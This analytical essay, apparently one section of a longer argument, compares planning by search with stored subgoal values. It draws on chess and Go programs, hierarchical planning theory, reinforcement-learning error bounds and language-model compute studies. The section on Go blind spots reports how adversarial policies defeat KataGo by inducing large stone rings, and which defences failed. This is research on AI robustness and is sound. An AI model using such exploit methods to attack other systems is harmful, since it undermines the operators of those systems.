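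Hand-made evaluation is closer to what premise 5 describes. Chess programs traditionally counted a queen as about nine pawns, which stores the value of an intermediate achievement without the reasons for it. But that number was only one term in a sum that the program applied at the end of a search, and a forced checkmate outranked any amount of material. Programs also got stronger when a network's evaluation of the whole position replaced the separate hand-set values. None of these programs divides a game into subgoals, so they are not evidence for premise 4 either.

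Games also make it unusually easy to keep a stored value tied to the final goal. The rules define the result exactly, every training game ends within a few hundred moves, and the training loss compares *v* with that result. An agent whose projects last for months would rarely get this correction. Even with frequent correction, Go networks have errors that an opponent can exploit.

The forgotten puzzles are the closest match to the worry behind premise 6. A preference for safe moves helps in most positions, but the network still acts on it when a winning line is available. The network could be starting to pursue a means for its own sake, but this could equally be an ordinary error from imitating the average result of a search. The error is also easy to correct by looking ahead. In 71% of the puzzles that the Chessformer network failed, the winning move was its second choice, so a search of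 only the network's top two moves would have tried it.

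## Where stored values fail

A chess network can replace much of the search, but it learned to do so from billions of search results, and it still misses forced mates that a short search would find. An agent that stores values has to learn them, keep them in memory, look them up and tolerate their errors. Several of these burdens grow as its tasks become longer and more varied, as does the computation needed for search.

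### Too many situations

The most ambitious kind of store holds the right action for every situation. Marcel Schoppers proposed this in 1987 for robots in unpredictable surroundings and called it a *universal plan*. An ordinary plan for stacking blocks fails if a baby knocks the tower over, whereas a universal plan already includes an action for that situation.

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, replied that such plans would be too big. A robot with *n* yes-or-no sensors can face 2^*n* situations. Even if it only decides whether to act in each one, there are 2^(2^*n*) possible plans. There are at most 16^*g* · (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1) circuits with *g* logic gates, because each gate is one of 16 types and each connection can come from any gate or sensor. To cover all the plans, *g* must grow exponentially with *n*. By this formula, a typical plan needs about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors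 and about 15 billion with 40.

But a typical plan in this sense is random, and useful plans may be much more regular. Schoppers defended his proposal by arguing that real planning problems have structure. Ginsberg had given the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. David Chapman answered in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with Blockhead, a program that solves the problem efficiently. Ginsberg didn't object to storing responses to all the likely situations, but he argued that an agent must also be able to think when something unlikely happens. For example, a person whose baby keeps moving the blocks might lock the baby in the bathroom or carry two blocks at once.

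Even a planning problem with a simple structure may have no good policy that can be stored compactly. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) constructs a family of planning problems with short descriptions, in which each feature of the next state depends on only a few features of the current one. It proves that for infinitely many problems in the family, no circuit of polynomial size computes a good policy, even if "good" means earning only a small fraction of the best reward, as long as that fraction shrinks no faster than polynomially as the problems grow.

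The proof relies on the fact that a questioner with limited time can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by putting random questions to an all-powerful witness. Allender and colleagues turned this exchange into a planning problem in which the agent plays the witness and earns a reward if it convinces the questioner. If a small circuit could do this well, it could replace the witness, and small circuits could then solve every problem in PSPACE.

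The theorem therefore assumes that they can't, meaning that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a different circuit for each input length and no limit on the time it takes to find the circuits. Under this assumption, no amount of training would produce the compact policy, because it does not exist. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ PSPACE, but complexity theorists widely believe it, and it doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

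An agent could still store the rules of these problems, which are short. It would then have a perfect world model but no known way to plan with it in a reasonable time. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) proves a similar gap for a broad class of problems. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can represent the rules and rewards at a small size, but they need exponential size to represent the optimal values. A deeper network might not need to be that large.

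### A game with nothing to learn

Values can be stored compactly only when a task has regularities, and some tasks have none. In the string game from the discussion of searchless chess, for example, the players add an A or a B to a string ten times, and a hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles the string each time.

This example is weak if the game always starts with an empty string, because there are only 1,023 positions in which a player has to move, and a network could memorize them. The example works better with a random starting string and a single player who makes all ten moves. SHA-256 produces strings of 256 bits, so there are about 10^77 possible starts, too many to memorize. Without search, the player wins half the time. A program that tries out sequences has to try two on average to find a winning one.

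Some real tasks are like this. Bitcoin miners look for an input whose hash falls below a target, and they have to try enormous numbers of inputs because earlier successes don't help them find the next one. Most tasks are much more regular, and chess lies somewhere in between. Many similar positions have similar values, but moving one piece by one square can turn a lost position into a won one. This may be partly why the searchless Chessformer network does so much worse on long forced mates than on short ones.

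### When looking up is slower than working out

Stored knowledge can also slow an agent down. Steven Minton ran into this in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules for guiding its own search. Each rule saved some search when it applied, but the program had to test every rule at every decision to find out whether it applied. Minton called this the *utility problem* and gave a formula for the worth of a rule:

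utility = average saving × frequency of use − average cost of testing.

Suppose a rule saves 50 milliseconds of search and applies at one decision in a hundred. It saves an average of half a millisecond per decision, so if checking whether it applies takes a millisecond each time, the program is faster without the rule. PRODIGY estimated these quantities as it worked and discarded rules with negative utility.

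Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described an extreme case in 1990. Their system, Soar, stored the result of each piece of problem-solving as a rule, or *chunk*. Chunks reduced the number of steps Soar needed, but some took so much work to match against the current situation that total running time sometimes rose sharply.

Testing whether a stored rule applies can take as much search as solving the original problem. Suppose the delivery robot learns the rule "if a chain of seven connected places leads to the key, follow it". To test the rule, it has to look for such a chain, and if every place has four neighbours, there are up to 4^7 = 16,384 chains to check, as many as in the original search. Tambe and his co-authors solved this problem by restricting how Soar could describe situations, so that each condition in a rule could match in only one way. Testing a rule then takes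 time proportional to its length, but the rules are less general and Soar may need more of them.

Later systems also spend time on look-ups, though rarely as much. Pattern databases for the 15-puzzle, for example, cut the number of nodes searched by a much larger factor than they cut the running time. A neural network has no list of rules to test, and one pass takes the same time however many examples it learned from. But storing more knowledge usually takes a larger network, which is slower. In their 2017 match, Stockfish examined about 875 positions for each one AlphaZero examined, so each of AlphaZero's evaluations had to be far more useful.

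### Errors that build up over long horizons

An agent also has to learn its values, and that gets harder as the horizon grows. In temporal-difference learning, which goes back to Samuel's checkers program, the learner corrects its estimate for each state using its own estimate for a later one. Any error in the later estimate is passed to the earlier one and added to that estimate's own error. If each step adds an overestimate of 0.1, the total error is 0.7 after seven steps and about 410 after 4,096. Errors are often in the same direction because a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick overestimates.

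*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a simulated combination lock. The lock has *H* states in a row, each with two actions. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. One learner updated its estimates from the next state, and another from the state 64 steps later. With *H* = 4,096, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,096 estimates for the first learner and 64 for the second.

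As the lock got longer, the one-step learner's performance fell much faster than the other learner's, and its values were much further from the true ones. Yet the two learners' estimates were about equally consistent with their own targets, so checking for consistency would not have revealed the problem. Larger networks and other training settings helped little or not at all.

Park and colleagues also tested four simulated robot tasks, including one that involves picking up and placing eight cubes. They used *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded behaviour, and gave it up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. They simplified the tasks in other ways, such as giving the agent exact positions instead of camera images. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. A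 network 35 times larger, which took eight days to train, was not enough either.

Shortening the horizon worked better. Updating from several steps ahead improved results on many of the tasks. Park and colleagues then built SHARSA, which proposes candidate subgoals, picks the one with the highest learned value and uses a second policy to reach it. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods that made real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered them all. Splitting the problem into two levels reduces the accumulated error but does not remove it, and SHARSA assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible over short stretches.

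This is better evidence for premises 4 and 5 than anything in chess or Go, because SHARSA uses subgoals and stores values for them. But the benefit comes from easier learning, and the experiments involve no search over future states. The value SHARSA stores also depends on the current state and the final goal, so the same subgoal gets a different value when the goal changes, rather than a fixed value stored without the reasons for it.

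A learner can avoid long chains of estimates by waiting for the actual outcome, as AlphaZero does, but outcomes are rare when projects last for months.

Planning has a similar weakness if the agent has to learn its world model. Small errors in predicting the next state compound when the agent predicts many states ahead. According to *Goal Space Planning with Reward Shaping* (Roice, 2024), these errors often make learning from simulated experience worse than learning without a model, even though learning with a model uses much more memory and computation.

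### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Even an accurate value can go out of date, as the value of the robot's key does when the caretaker leaves the door open. A learned value can also be wrong from the start in situations that were rare in training. The best-studied example is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, based on AlphaZero's design.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of connected stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence, and its estimate often falls only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games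 and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested an explanation. A group of stones survives only while it has *liberties*, the empty points next to it. The network passes information between neighbouring points, so it may add up liberties along a chain of stones. If the chain closes into a ring, the count can include the same liberties several times. Wu estimates that large vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so few training games would have corrected the mistake.

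More search helped KataGo against the adversary, but the improvement took a great deal of computation. With 4,096 simulations per move, already enough to play far beyond human strength, KataGo won 3% of its games. With 10 million, about 2,400 times as many, it won 28% of a 50-game sample, and that much search takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Search is a poor remedy because it relies on the same network to evaluate the position at the end of each line of play. Until the capture is close, the network misjudges nearly all of these positions. Averaging many evaluations can cancel their errors, as DeepMind had suggested, only if the errors go in different directions, and here nearly all of them overestimate KataGo's chances.

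In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers trained new adversaries against every defended program, and each program lost many games to at least one adversary that again used rings. Another adversary, which did not use rings, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations by getting it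 to give away two stones for no benefit. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defence | Simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
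| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the fourth row needed only about a quarter of the computation that went into the defended program. The defences did make attacks harder. Another adversary, trained against the same nine-round program, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a fixed attack also took little computation. However, the networks did not generalize from one version of the attack to the next, although people can easily see that all these rings are the same trick.

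Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) with a network that mixes transformer layers with the older kind. It reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. However, they measured this on 24 recorded games by the original adversary, so they tested only a fixed attack. KataGo had moved its main training to transformer models by September 2026, but the result of Tseng and colleagues suggests that this change alone will not remove the blind spot.

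Programs of this type have also had trouble with *ladders*, long zigzag chases across the board that beginners learn to read. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists both rings and ladders as problems, and uses solvers that prove the result of a local fight by exhaustive search. Such a proof does not depend on a learned estimate, but solvers can produce one only when the fight is small enough.

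### Weighing search against storage

Minton's formula can be extended to include the computation used to acquire a stored value. The searchless chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from 15.3 billion move scores that Stockfish had worked out by search. Ignoring the computation needed to train and run it, the network saves computation only after it has scored more than 15.3 billion moves that would otherwise each have needed a search of the same length. At about 30 legal moves per position, that is roughly half a billion positions. A popular chess program could reach that number, but an agent planning a one-off project could not, unless what it learned elsewhere carried over.

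Premises 1 to 3 compare the computation that search needs with the computing power available, but they leave out the difficulty of storing values, which also grows. A longer horizon lets more error build up in learned values, and a broader set of tasks brings more situations to cover and more room for blind spots like KataGo's. The growing computation needed for search therefore favours storing values only where the difficulty of storing them grows more slowly, which is most likely when an agent repeatedly meets similar situations and soon finds out how they ended.

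## How the split between search and storage changes with more compute

An agent with more computing power can both plan and learn stored values faster, so it isn't obvious which it should do more of. That depends on how often it needs the same value, how quickly stored values go out of date, and how far ahead it has to look.

### When storing pays

Minton's formula, extended to include the effort of learning, gives a break-even rule. An agent needs the same answer *n* times. Planning takes *P* each time, learning the answer takes *L* once, and looking it up takes *u*. A fraction *q* of the look-ups return something out of date, and each of these loses *D*. Storing pays when

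*nP* > *L* + *nu* + *nqD*,

that is, after *L*/(*P* − *u* − *qD*) uses. If *u* + *qD* is as large as *P*, it never pays.

Suppose the delivery robot stands still for 20 seconds while it plans a trip to the depot, but can look up the value of the key in 0.1 seconds. Learning that value takes 1,000 seconds of computation. On one delivery in a hundred the depot door is already open, and a robot that relies on the stored value wastes three minutes fetching the key from the office. This adds an average of 1.8 seconds per delivery. Each use of the stored value therefore saves 18.1 seconds on average, which makes up for the learning time after 56 deliveries, or four weeks at two deliveries a day.

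The robot also delivers twice a year to a warehouse with its own lock. With the same figures, storing the value of that key would become worthwhile only after 28 years, by which time the warehouse will probably have changed the lock, so the robot should plan those trips from scratch. It should also plan the depot trips from scratch if the door is open more often than about one time in nine, because the wasted visits then take longer than the planning.

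If the robot's computer is ten times as fast, planning takes 2 seconds and learning takes 100, but driving to the office takes as long as before. Storing answers then saves only 0.19 seconds per delivery, so it takes about 530 deliveries, instead of 56, to make up for the learning time. With a computer twelve times as fast, storing never saves time overall. If stored answers never went out of date, a faster computer would cut all these times by the same factor, and the break-even point would not change. Extra computing power therefore favours planning because stored answers go out of date, which fits the rival expectation that capable agents will store less. Longer tasks favour storage. Two more actions multiply the robot's planning time by 16, which more than cancels the gain from the faster computer.

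The same arithmetic applies to language models, where training is the computation used for learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a large training run can add little computation per query if the model will answer billions of them, while heavy computation at query time makes sense for a few valuable queries. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that training models to reason before translating shortened their reasoning later. On about 18,100 sentences, one model wrote 6.3 million tokens (pieces of words) after such training and 20.7 million without it. The translations were only marginally better, so most of the benefit came from using less computation later.

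*TRACES* (2026) measured a break-even point. It trains a small classifier to decide when a reasoning model can stop, using examples of the model's reasoning labelled by another model. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, one version had saved as much compute as its whole training had used by the time the model had generated 100,000 tokens, or ten problems if a solution takes 10,000 tokens. The classifier had trained on problems from the same competition, so this is the favourable case of a task that keeps recurring.

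### How far search corrects a wrong value

Most strong programs search a few steps and then use a stored value, so extra computing power can go into a deeper search or a more accurate value. A standard bound compares the two using a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies the weight of a reward by γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half, and the agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps.

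Let every stored value be wrong by at most ε. An agent that looks one step ahead may overrate a bad next state by ε and underrate a good one by ε, so a single choice can lose up to 2γε. It can make a mistake like this at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The total loss is therefore at most 2γε/(1 − γ), the bound that *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives for one-step look-ahead. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a *k*-step search chooses the same action as a one-step search on values that the agent has already improved *k* − 1 times. Each improvement multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the bound becomes

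2γ^*k* ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, one step of look-ahead gives a bound of 198ε. Halving this bound by search takes about 69 more steps, which multiplies the work of an exhaustive search by *b*^69 if the agent has *b* options at each step. With four options, that is about 3.5 × 10^41. Halving ε through better training also halves the bound. With γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of ten steps, halving the bound by search takes seven more steps. The number of extra steps is roughly 0.69/(1 − γ), so it grows in proportion to the horizon, and the work of exhaustive search grows exponentially with it.

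This bound covers the worst case, and real losses can be much smaller. If every stored value is too high by exactly ε, the agent still ranks its actions correctly and loses nothing. When γ is 0.99, each extra step of look-ahead lowers the bound by only 1%, yet 400 simulations per move added nearly 500 rating points to AlphaZero compared with one-step look-ahead on its value network.

Small errors also change few decisions. An error of ε can make the agent choose wrongly only when two actions differ by less than about 2ε. If small differences of every size are equally common, halving ε halves both the number of wrong choices and the average loss from each, so the total loss falls by three quarters. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same effect in terms of Newton's method, a way of solving equations that roughly squares the error at each step once it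 is close to the solution. Choosing an action by looking ahead from stored values amounts to one Newton step towards the correct values. Better training therefore makes search more effective, so the two are complements as well as substitutes.

The figure of 69 steps also assumes that the agent replans after every action. An agent that follows each *k*-step plan to the end can make the mistake only once every *k* steps, so its bound is 2γ^*k* ε/(1 − γ^*k*). With γ = 0.99, increasing *k* from 1 to 2 roughly halves the bound, from 198ε to 98.5ε.

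*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound of this second form that also allows for errors in the world model. If the model's predicted probabilities are wrong by at most ε_m and rewards are at most 1 per step, so that the largest possible total reward is 1/(1 − γ), the theorem's model-error term simplifies to 2γε_m/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, a model that is off by one part in a thousand could lose the agent 19.8 points out of a possible 100. Deeper search can remove the effect of errors in the stored values, but it leaves the model-error term unchanged.

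Looking too far ahead can lower an agent's success rate. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) tested language-model agents that imagine future steps before acting. Their success rate peaked at a moderate number of steps and then declined, while computation rose sharply. Agents that chose how far to look at each decision succeeded more often with much less computation, and outperformed agents that picked the distance at random. Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues (2022), in *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead*, likewise found that a fixed look-ahead of more than one step is often wasteful, and let the depth depend on the state and its estimated value.

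An agent can store its search results, as AlphaZero does, but whether its stored values improve depends on how it updates them. Suppose the agent searches five steps ahead, plays five steps, and updates its values from the rewards it received plus the old stored value of the state it reached. Efroni and colleagues proved that the largest error in the stored values can then grow, and with γ = 0.99 it can nearly double. If the update instead uses the search's value for the state it reached, the largest error shrinks by about 5% each round, given a mild condition on the starting values.

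### Measured exchange rates

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then had saved versions play one another with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training let an agent play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position.

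Jones had expected search to improve play with much less computation than training, so he was surprised by how easily one could be exchanged for the other. His explanation is that search has to find a good move only for the position on the board, while training has to improve play in all positions. The exchange rate compares proportions, though, and a tenfold increase in training takes far more computation than the search it saves on one move. Whether the extra training is worthwhile therefore still depends on the number of moves.

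Let *T* be the training compute, *S* the search compute per move, and *n* the number of moves the agent will play. Ten times as much training replaces 15 times as much search, and log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, so at equal strength *S* is proportional to *T*^(−1.18). The total compute *T* + *nS* is then smallest when *T* = 1.18*nS*, which means training takes about 54% of the total whatever *n* is. An agent that will play a hundred times as many moves at the same strength should get 8.3 times as much training and use a twelfth of the search on each move. If the budget grows but the number of moves stays the same, training and search should grow in the same proportion.

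In Hex, using an agent more shifts the mix towards storage, but more compute alone doesn't. This agrees with the break-even rule for answers that never go out of date, which applies because the rules of Hex don't change. The result is for one simple game and may not hold elsewhere. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between training compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but that relation alone isn't enough to work out how much search a given amount of training can replace.

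For language models, the rate depends on the task and on how well the system judges its own attempts. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simple mathematical model in which a system draws several candidate answers and a reward model picks the best. In this model, extra candidates are a better use of compute than extra training when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes a similar trade-off within search, where more accurate evaluators leave less compute for searching deeply. Across the studies it covers, using about 20–30% of run-time compute for evaluation works well.

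Training can also direct a search without shortening it. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest ideas that a larger model follows when it attempts a problem. For each training problem, the larger model generates 1,024 answers and a judge grades every one. In use, the small model adds one short call to attempts that the larger model would make anyway, so the search takes about as much compute as before but follows better ideas.

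Developers who expect a model to do a lot of search may also want to store what it learns in fewer parameters. The usual rules for dividing training compute between model size and data assume that the model answers each question once. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that when a model will answer each question many times, it is better to overtrain it, which means training a smaller model on more data than those rules recommend. Each attempt then takes less compute.

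### People under time pressure

People seem to make a similar trade when they have less time to think. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, gave 30 students a game with two choices in a row. Each choice led to one state 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time. The second choice led to one of four final states, only one of which held a reward. The reward moved about every five rounds. Half the students had two seconds for each choice, and the other half had 0.7 seconds.

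A player's next move after finding the reward shows how far ahead they plan. Suppose the first choice had its usual result, the second had its rare one, and the player found the reward. A player who plans all the way knows that the other first choice is more likely to lead to that final state, and switches. A player who plans one step and then uses a stored value for the middle state remembers only that the middle state turned out well, and repeats the first choice. A player acting purely from habit would also repeat it, but would do the same after any rewarded first choice, even one that had led to its rare middle state.

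In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one-step planning with stored values explained the first choices best, and pure habit played no part. The group with less time relied more on the stored values. The groups were small, the plans were at most two steps deep, and one direct comparison, after unrewarded rounds, showed no difference in the use of stored values. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) followed up with *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, which studied how such a planner should decide how deep and in which direction to search.

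### Whether trained networks will search

Alignment researchers sometimes call planning on the spot *direct optimization* and learning a function from problems to solutions *amortized optimization*, because learning spreads the effort of finding solutions over many later uses. One view is that the most capable systems will combine the two, for the same reasons AlphaZero does. On this view, more compute lets a direct optimizer find plans unlike anything it has done before, while it brings an amortized one closer to the solutions in its training data. The training data are less of a limit when they come from the system's own searches, because those solutions also improve with more compute.

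Researchers also disagree about whether training a single network tends to produce search or stored heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training may favour learned search, partly because a search procedure with a simple goal has a shorter description than a long list of responses. Critics answer that training adjusts a network with a fixed number of parameters and layers rather than looking for the shortest program, so layers used to compare options can't be used to improve the policy directly. Short programs can also be very slow. One that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order would need about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average for 20 items. With a fixed amount of computation, a set of stored heuristics could easily outperform learned search.

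In the broad sense, a general search is any method that can take a wide range of goals and return a plan for each. Trying options one after another is only the crudest kind. People working on a hard problem compare very few complete solutions and spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. A network with a limited number of layers might do something similar.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as "search". The look-ahead inside Leela's chess network suggests that a fixed computation budget leaves room for a little planning. But the budget is fixed only for one pass through a network. A language model that writes out its reasoning runs the network again for every token, so it can use more computation on a harder problem. The fixed-budget argument is therefore a good reason to expect heuristics within each pass, but a weak reason to expect the whole system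 to do little search.

### Total storage and reliance on it

With more compute, agents could store more in total and still depend less on what they have stored in each decision. In a *k*-step search, the stored value at the end has a weight of γ^*k* in the estimate of a plan's worth. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 99% after one step and 50% after 69. A robot with a faster computer could store values for more sites and also look further ahead on each trip, which would reduce the weight of the stored values in each decision. Growth in total storage is therefore no evidence for premise 5, which requires agents to depend on stored subgoal worth when they act.

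Suppose the effort people and machines put into working out new answers grows at a steady exponential rate, *g*, and every answer stays useful. The stock of stored answers is then the sum of all past effort, which equals 1/*g* years of effort at the current level. If effort grows by 3% a year, the stock equals about 34 years of current effort. If effort grows 3.3-fold a year, like the total capacity of AI chips, the stock equals only ten months. The stock grows faster in the second case, but working out new answers is much more important relative to it.

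Both figures are lower if answers go out of date. If answers lose 10% of their relevance a year, the stock is worth about 7.4 years of current effort under slow growth and nine months under fast growth. In both cases the ratio of the stock to current effort settles at a constant, so under steady exponential growth stored answers never become irrelevant, however fast the growth is. If effort stops growing and answers stay useful, the stock grows relative to current effort every year.

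The result is different for a single agent, which may have access to most of the stock but supplies only a small share of the new effort. If all the new computing power goes into running more agents at the same speed, each one can plan no further ahead than before while the shared stock grows 3.3-fold a year, so each has a reason to rely more on stored answers. If the new computing power instead makes each agent faster, the stock still equals ten months of the agents' combined effort, and each agent can check more of what it looks up.

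## How subgoals shorten a search

Extra computing power extends an exhaustive search by only a few steps. Subgoals save work by replacing one long search with several short ones.

Suppose the shortest plan has *d* actions, the agent has *b* options at each decision, and it knows *k* − 1 states that lie at even intervals along the plan. It can search from the start to the first of these states, from there to the second, and so on up to the goal. Each of the *k* searches is only *d*/*k* actions deep, so the number of sequences falls from *b^d* to

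*k* · *b*^(*d*/*k*).

With ten options at each step, twelve actions and three evenly spaced subgoals, *k* is 4, and the agent examines 4 × 10^3 = 4,000 sequences instead of 10^12. The delivery robot has two natural subgoals, holding the key after two actions and having the door open after five. Its three searches cover 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^2 = 96 sequences instead of 4^7 = 16,384.

If the subgoals stay three actions apart, a plan of 24 actions requires searching 8,000 sequences and a plan of 120 actions requires searching 40,000, so the work grows in proportion to the horizon. Pattern databases for the Rubik's Cube did not achieve this because they shortened the search by only a fixed number of moves.

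### What the formula assumes

- The agent knows the subgoals. If it has ten candidates for each of the three instead, it can search three actions deep from the start and from all thirty candidates. That takes 31,000 sequences, which is still very few.
- It knows their order. Three subgoals have six possible orders, but ten have about 3.6 million.
- It can reach each subgoal from the one before, and no stretch is much longer than the rest. If the stretches are nine, one, one and one action long, the total is about a billion sequences.
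- Reaching one subgoal does not undo another. If two of the four stretches interfere, the agent has to plan them together, in a search six actions deep with a million sequences.

The last assumption fails for the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube. The obvious subgoals are to put the pieces in place one at a time, but Korf (1985) pointed out that every known method had to disturb pieces that were already in place. His program therefore searched for sequences of moves that disturb these pieces and then restore them.

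### Finding subgoals by leaving out details

An agent that doesn't know its subgoals can look for them in a simplified version of the problem. Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon used this idea in the General Problem Solver in 1959, and Earl Sacerdoti turned it into a working robot planner, ABSTRIPS, in 1974. ABSTRIPS ranks the preconditions of actions by how hard they are to achieve. It first makes a plan that satisfies only the hardest ones, then adds the others back rank by rank. The steps of each rough plan become subgoals for the next, and the planner fills the gaps between them.

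If the delivery robot's planner ignores how the robot gets around outside, its rough plan is to take the key, unlock the door, go in and set the parcel down. Adding the three missing drives gives the shortest possible plan, which has seven actions. If the planner ignores the lock instead, its rough plan is to drive to the door, go in and set the parcel down. The robot then reaches the locked door without the key, and filling that gap produces a plan of nine actions.

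In 1987 Korf analysed how much several levels of abstraction can reduce search. In a road network with a million places, a thousand of them motorway junctions, a blind search may visit all million. A planner that uses the junctions visits about a thousand places to find a junction near the start, a thousand junctions to find a route to one near the destination, and a thousand places around the destination. This total of about 3,000 grows with the square root of the number of places. If there are more levels, each with a tenth as many places as the one below, the planner visits about ten places per level on the way up and again on the way down, or roughly a hundred in total. That number grows only logarithmically, but the planner must already know the roads between junctions.

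A planner that has to work out the details between subgoals needs more effort. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang calculate this effort for a regular hierarchy in which each refinement makes the plan *m* times longer and each gap takes a search *m* actions deep. With *m* = 3 and ten options at each step, a plan of 27 actions has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 gaps, and filling them takes 13,000 sequences, compared with 10^27 without subgoals. A plan of 81 actions takes 40,000. These totals include the work of finding the subgoals.

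Craig Knoblock had proved a similar reduction in search, from exponential to linear, in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning*, while noting that its assumptions are hard to guarantee. His later chapter *Empirical Results* demonstrates it on the Tower of Hanoi. A planner can first plan for the largest disc alone, which takes one move. Adding the next largest disc brings the plan to three moves, and adding a third brings it to seven. At each stage the planner only has to fill short gaps between the steps it already has, so the search is linear in the length of the plan, though the plan still roughly doubles with each disc.

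### Rough plans that cannot be completed

These gains depend on what Bacchus and Yang call the *downward refinement property*, which means that if the problem has a solution, the planner can complete every rough plan without going back to change it. Suppose the key to the depot's side entrance is lost. A rough plan that ignores locks may use that entrance. The planner finds the mistake only when it tries to fill in the details, and must then start again with another rough plan.

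In experiments with ABSTRIPS and a later planner, ABTWEAK, abstraction made search more efficient only when the planner could complete most of its rough plans. Otherwise it sometimes slowed the search. Bacchus and Yang therefore gave each rough plan a probability *p* of having a valid refinement. Earlier analyses had assumed the ideal case, *p* = 1. Their program HIGHPOINT made planning significantly faster by testing and adjusting the hierarchies made by Knoblock's ALPINE system.

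A rough plan can also be possible to complete and still lead to a far longer plan than necessary. Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, recall their 1995 proof that Knoblock's method can produce plans exponentially longer than the shortest one. In an invented example of how this could happen, a short road to the depot has a gate that opens only after someone solves a 64-disc Tower of Hanoi, and a slightly longer road has no gate. A planner whose rough plan ignores gates chooses the short road. It can fill in this plan without backtracking, but the finished plan has more than 10^19 moves.

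Subgoals therefore make long plans practical to compute only when the simplified problem keeps the details that matter, and Bäckström and Jonsson note that few, if any, abstraction methods give a guarantee. This weakens the inference in premise 4 that an agent will use subgoals because search takes a lot of computation. A capable agent has a strong reason to use subgoals when the task splits cleanly, but in other tasks they can take more computation than they save.

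### Macro-actions and options

Reinforcement learning has its own versions of these ideas. A *macro-action* is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent treats as one. An *option*, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999, is more flexible. It consists of a policy, the states in which the agent can start following it, and a condition for stopping. For example, a "fetch the key" option could start anywhere in the yard and stop when the robot has the key, and its policy could steer around a van that blocks the way. An option includes a way to reach a subgoal but doesn't store the subgoal's value.

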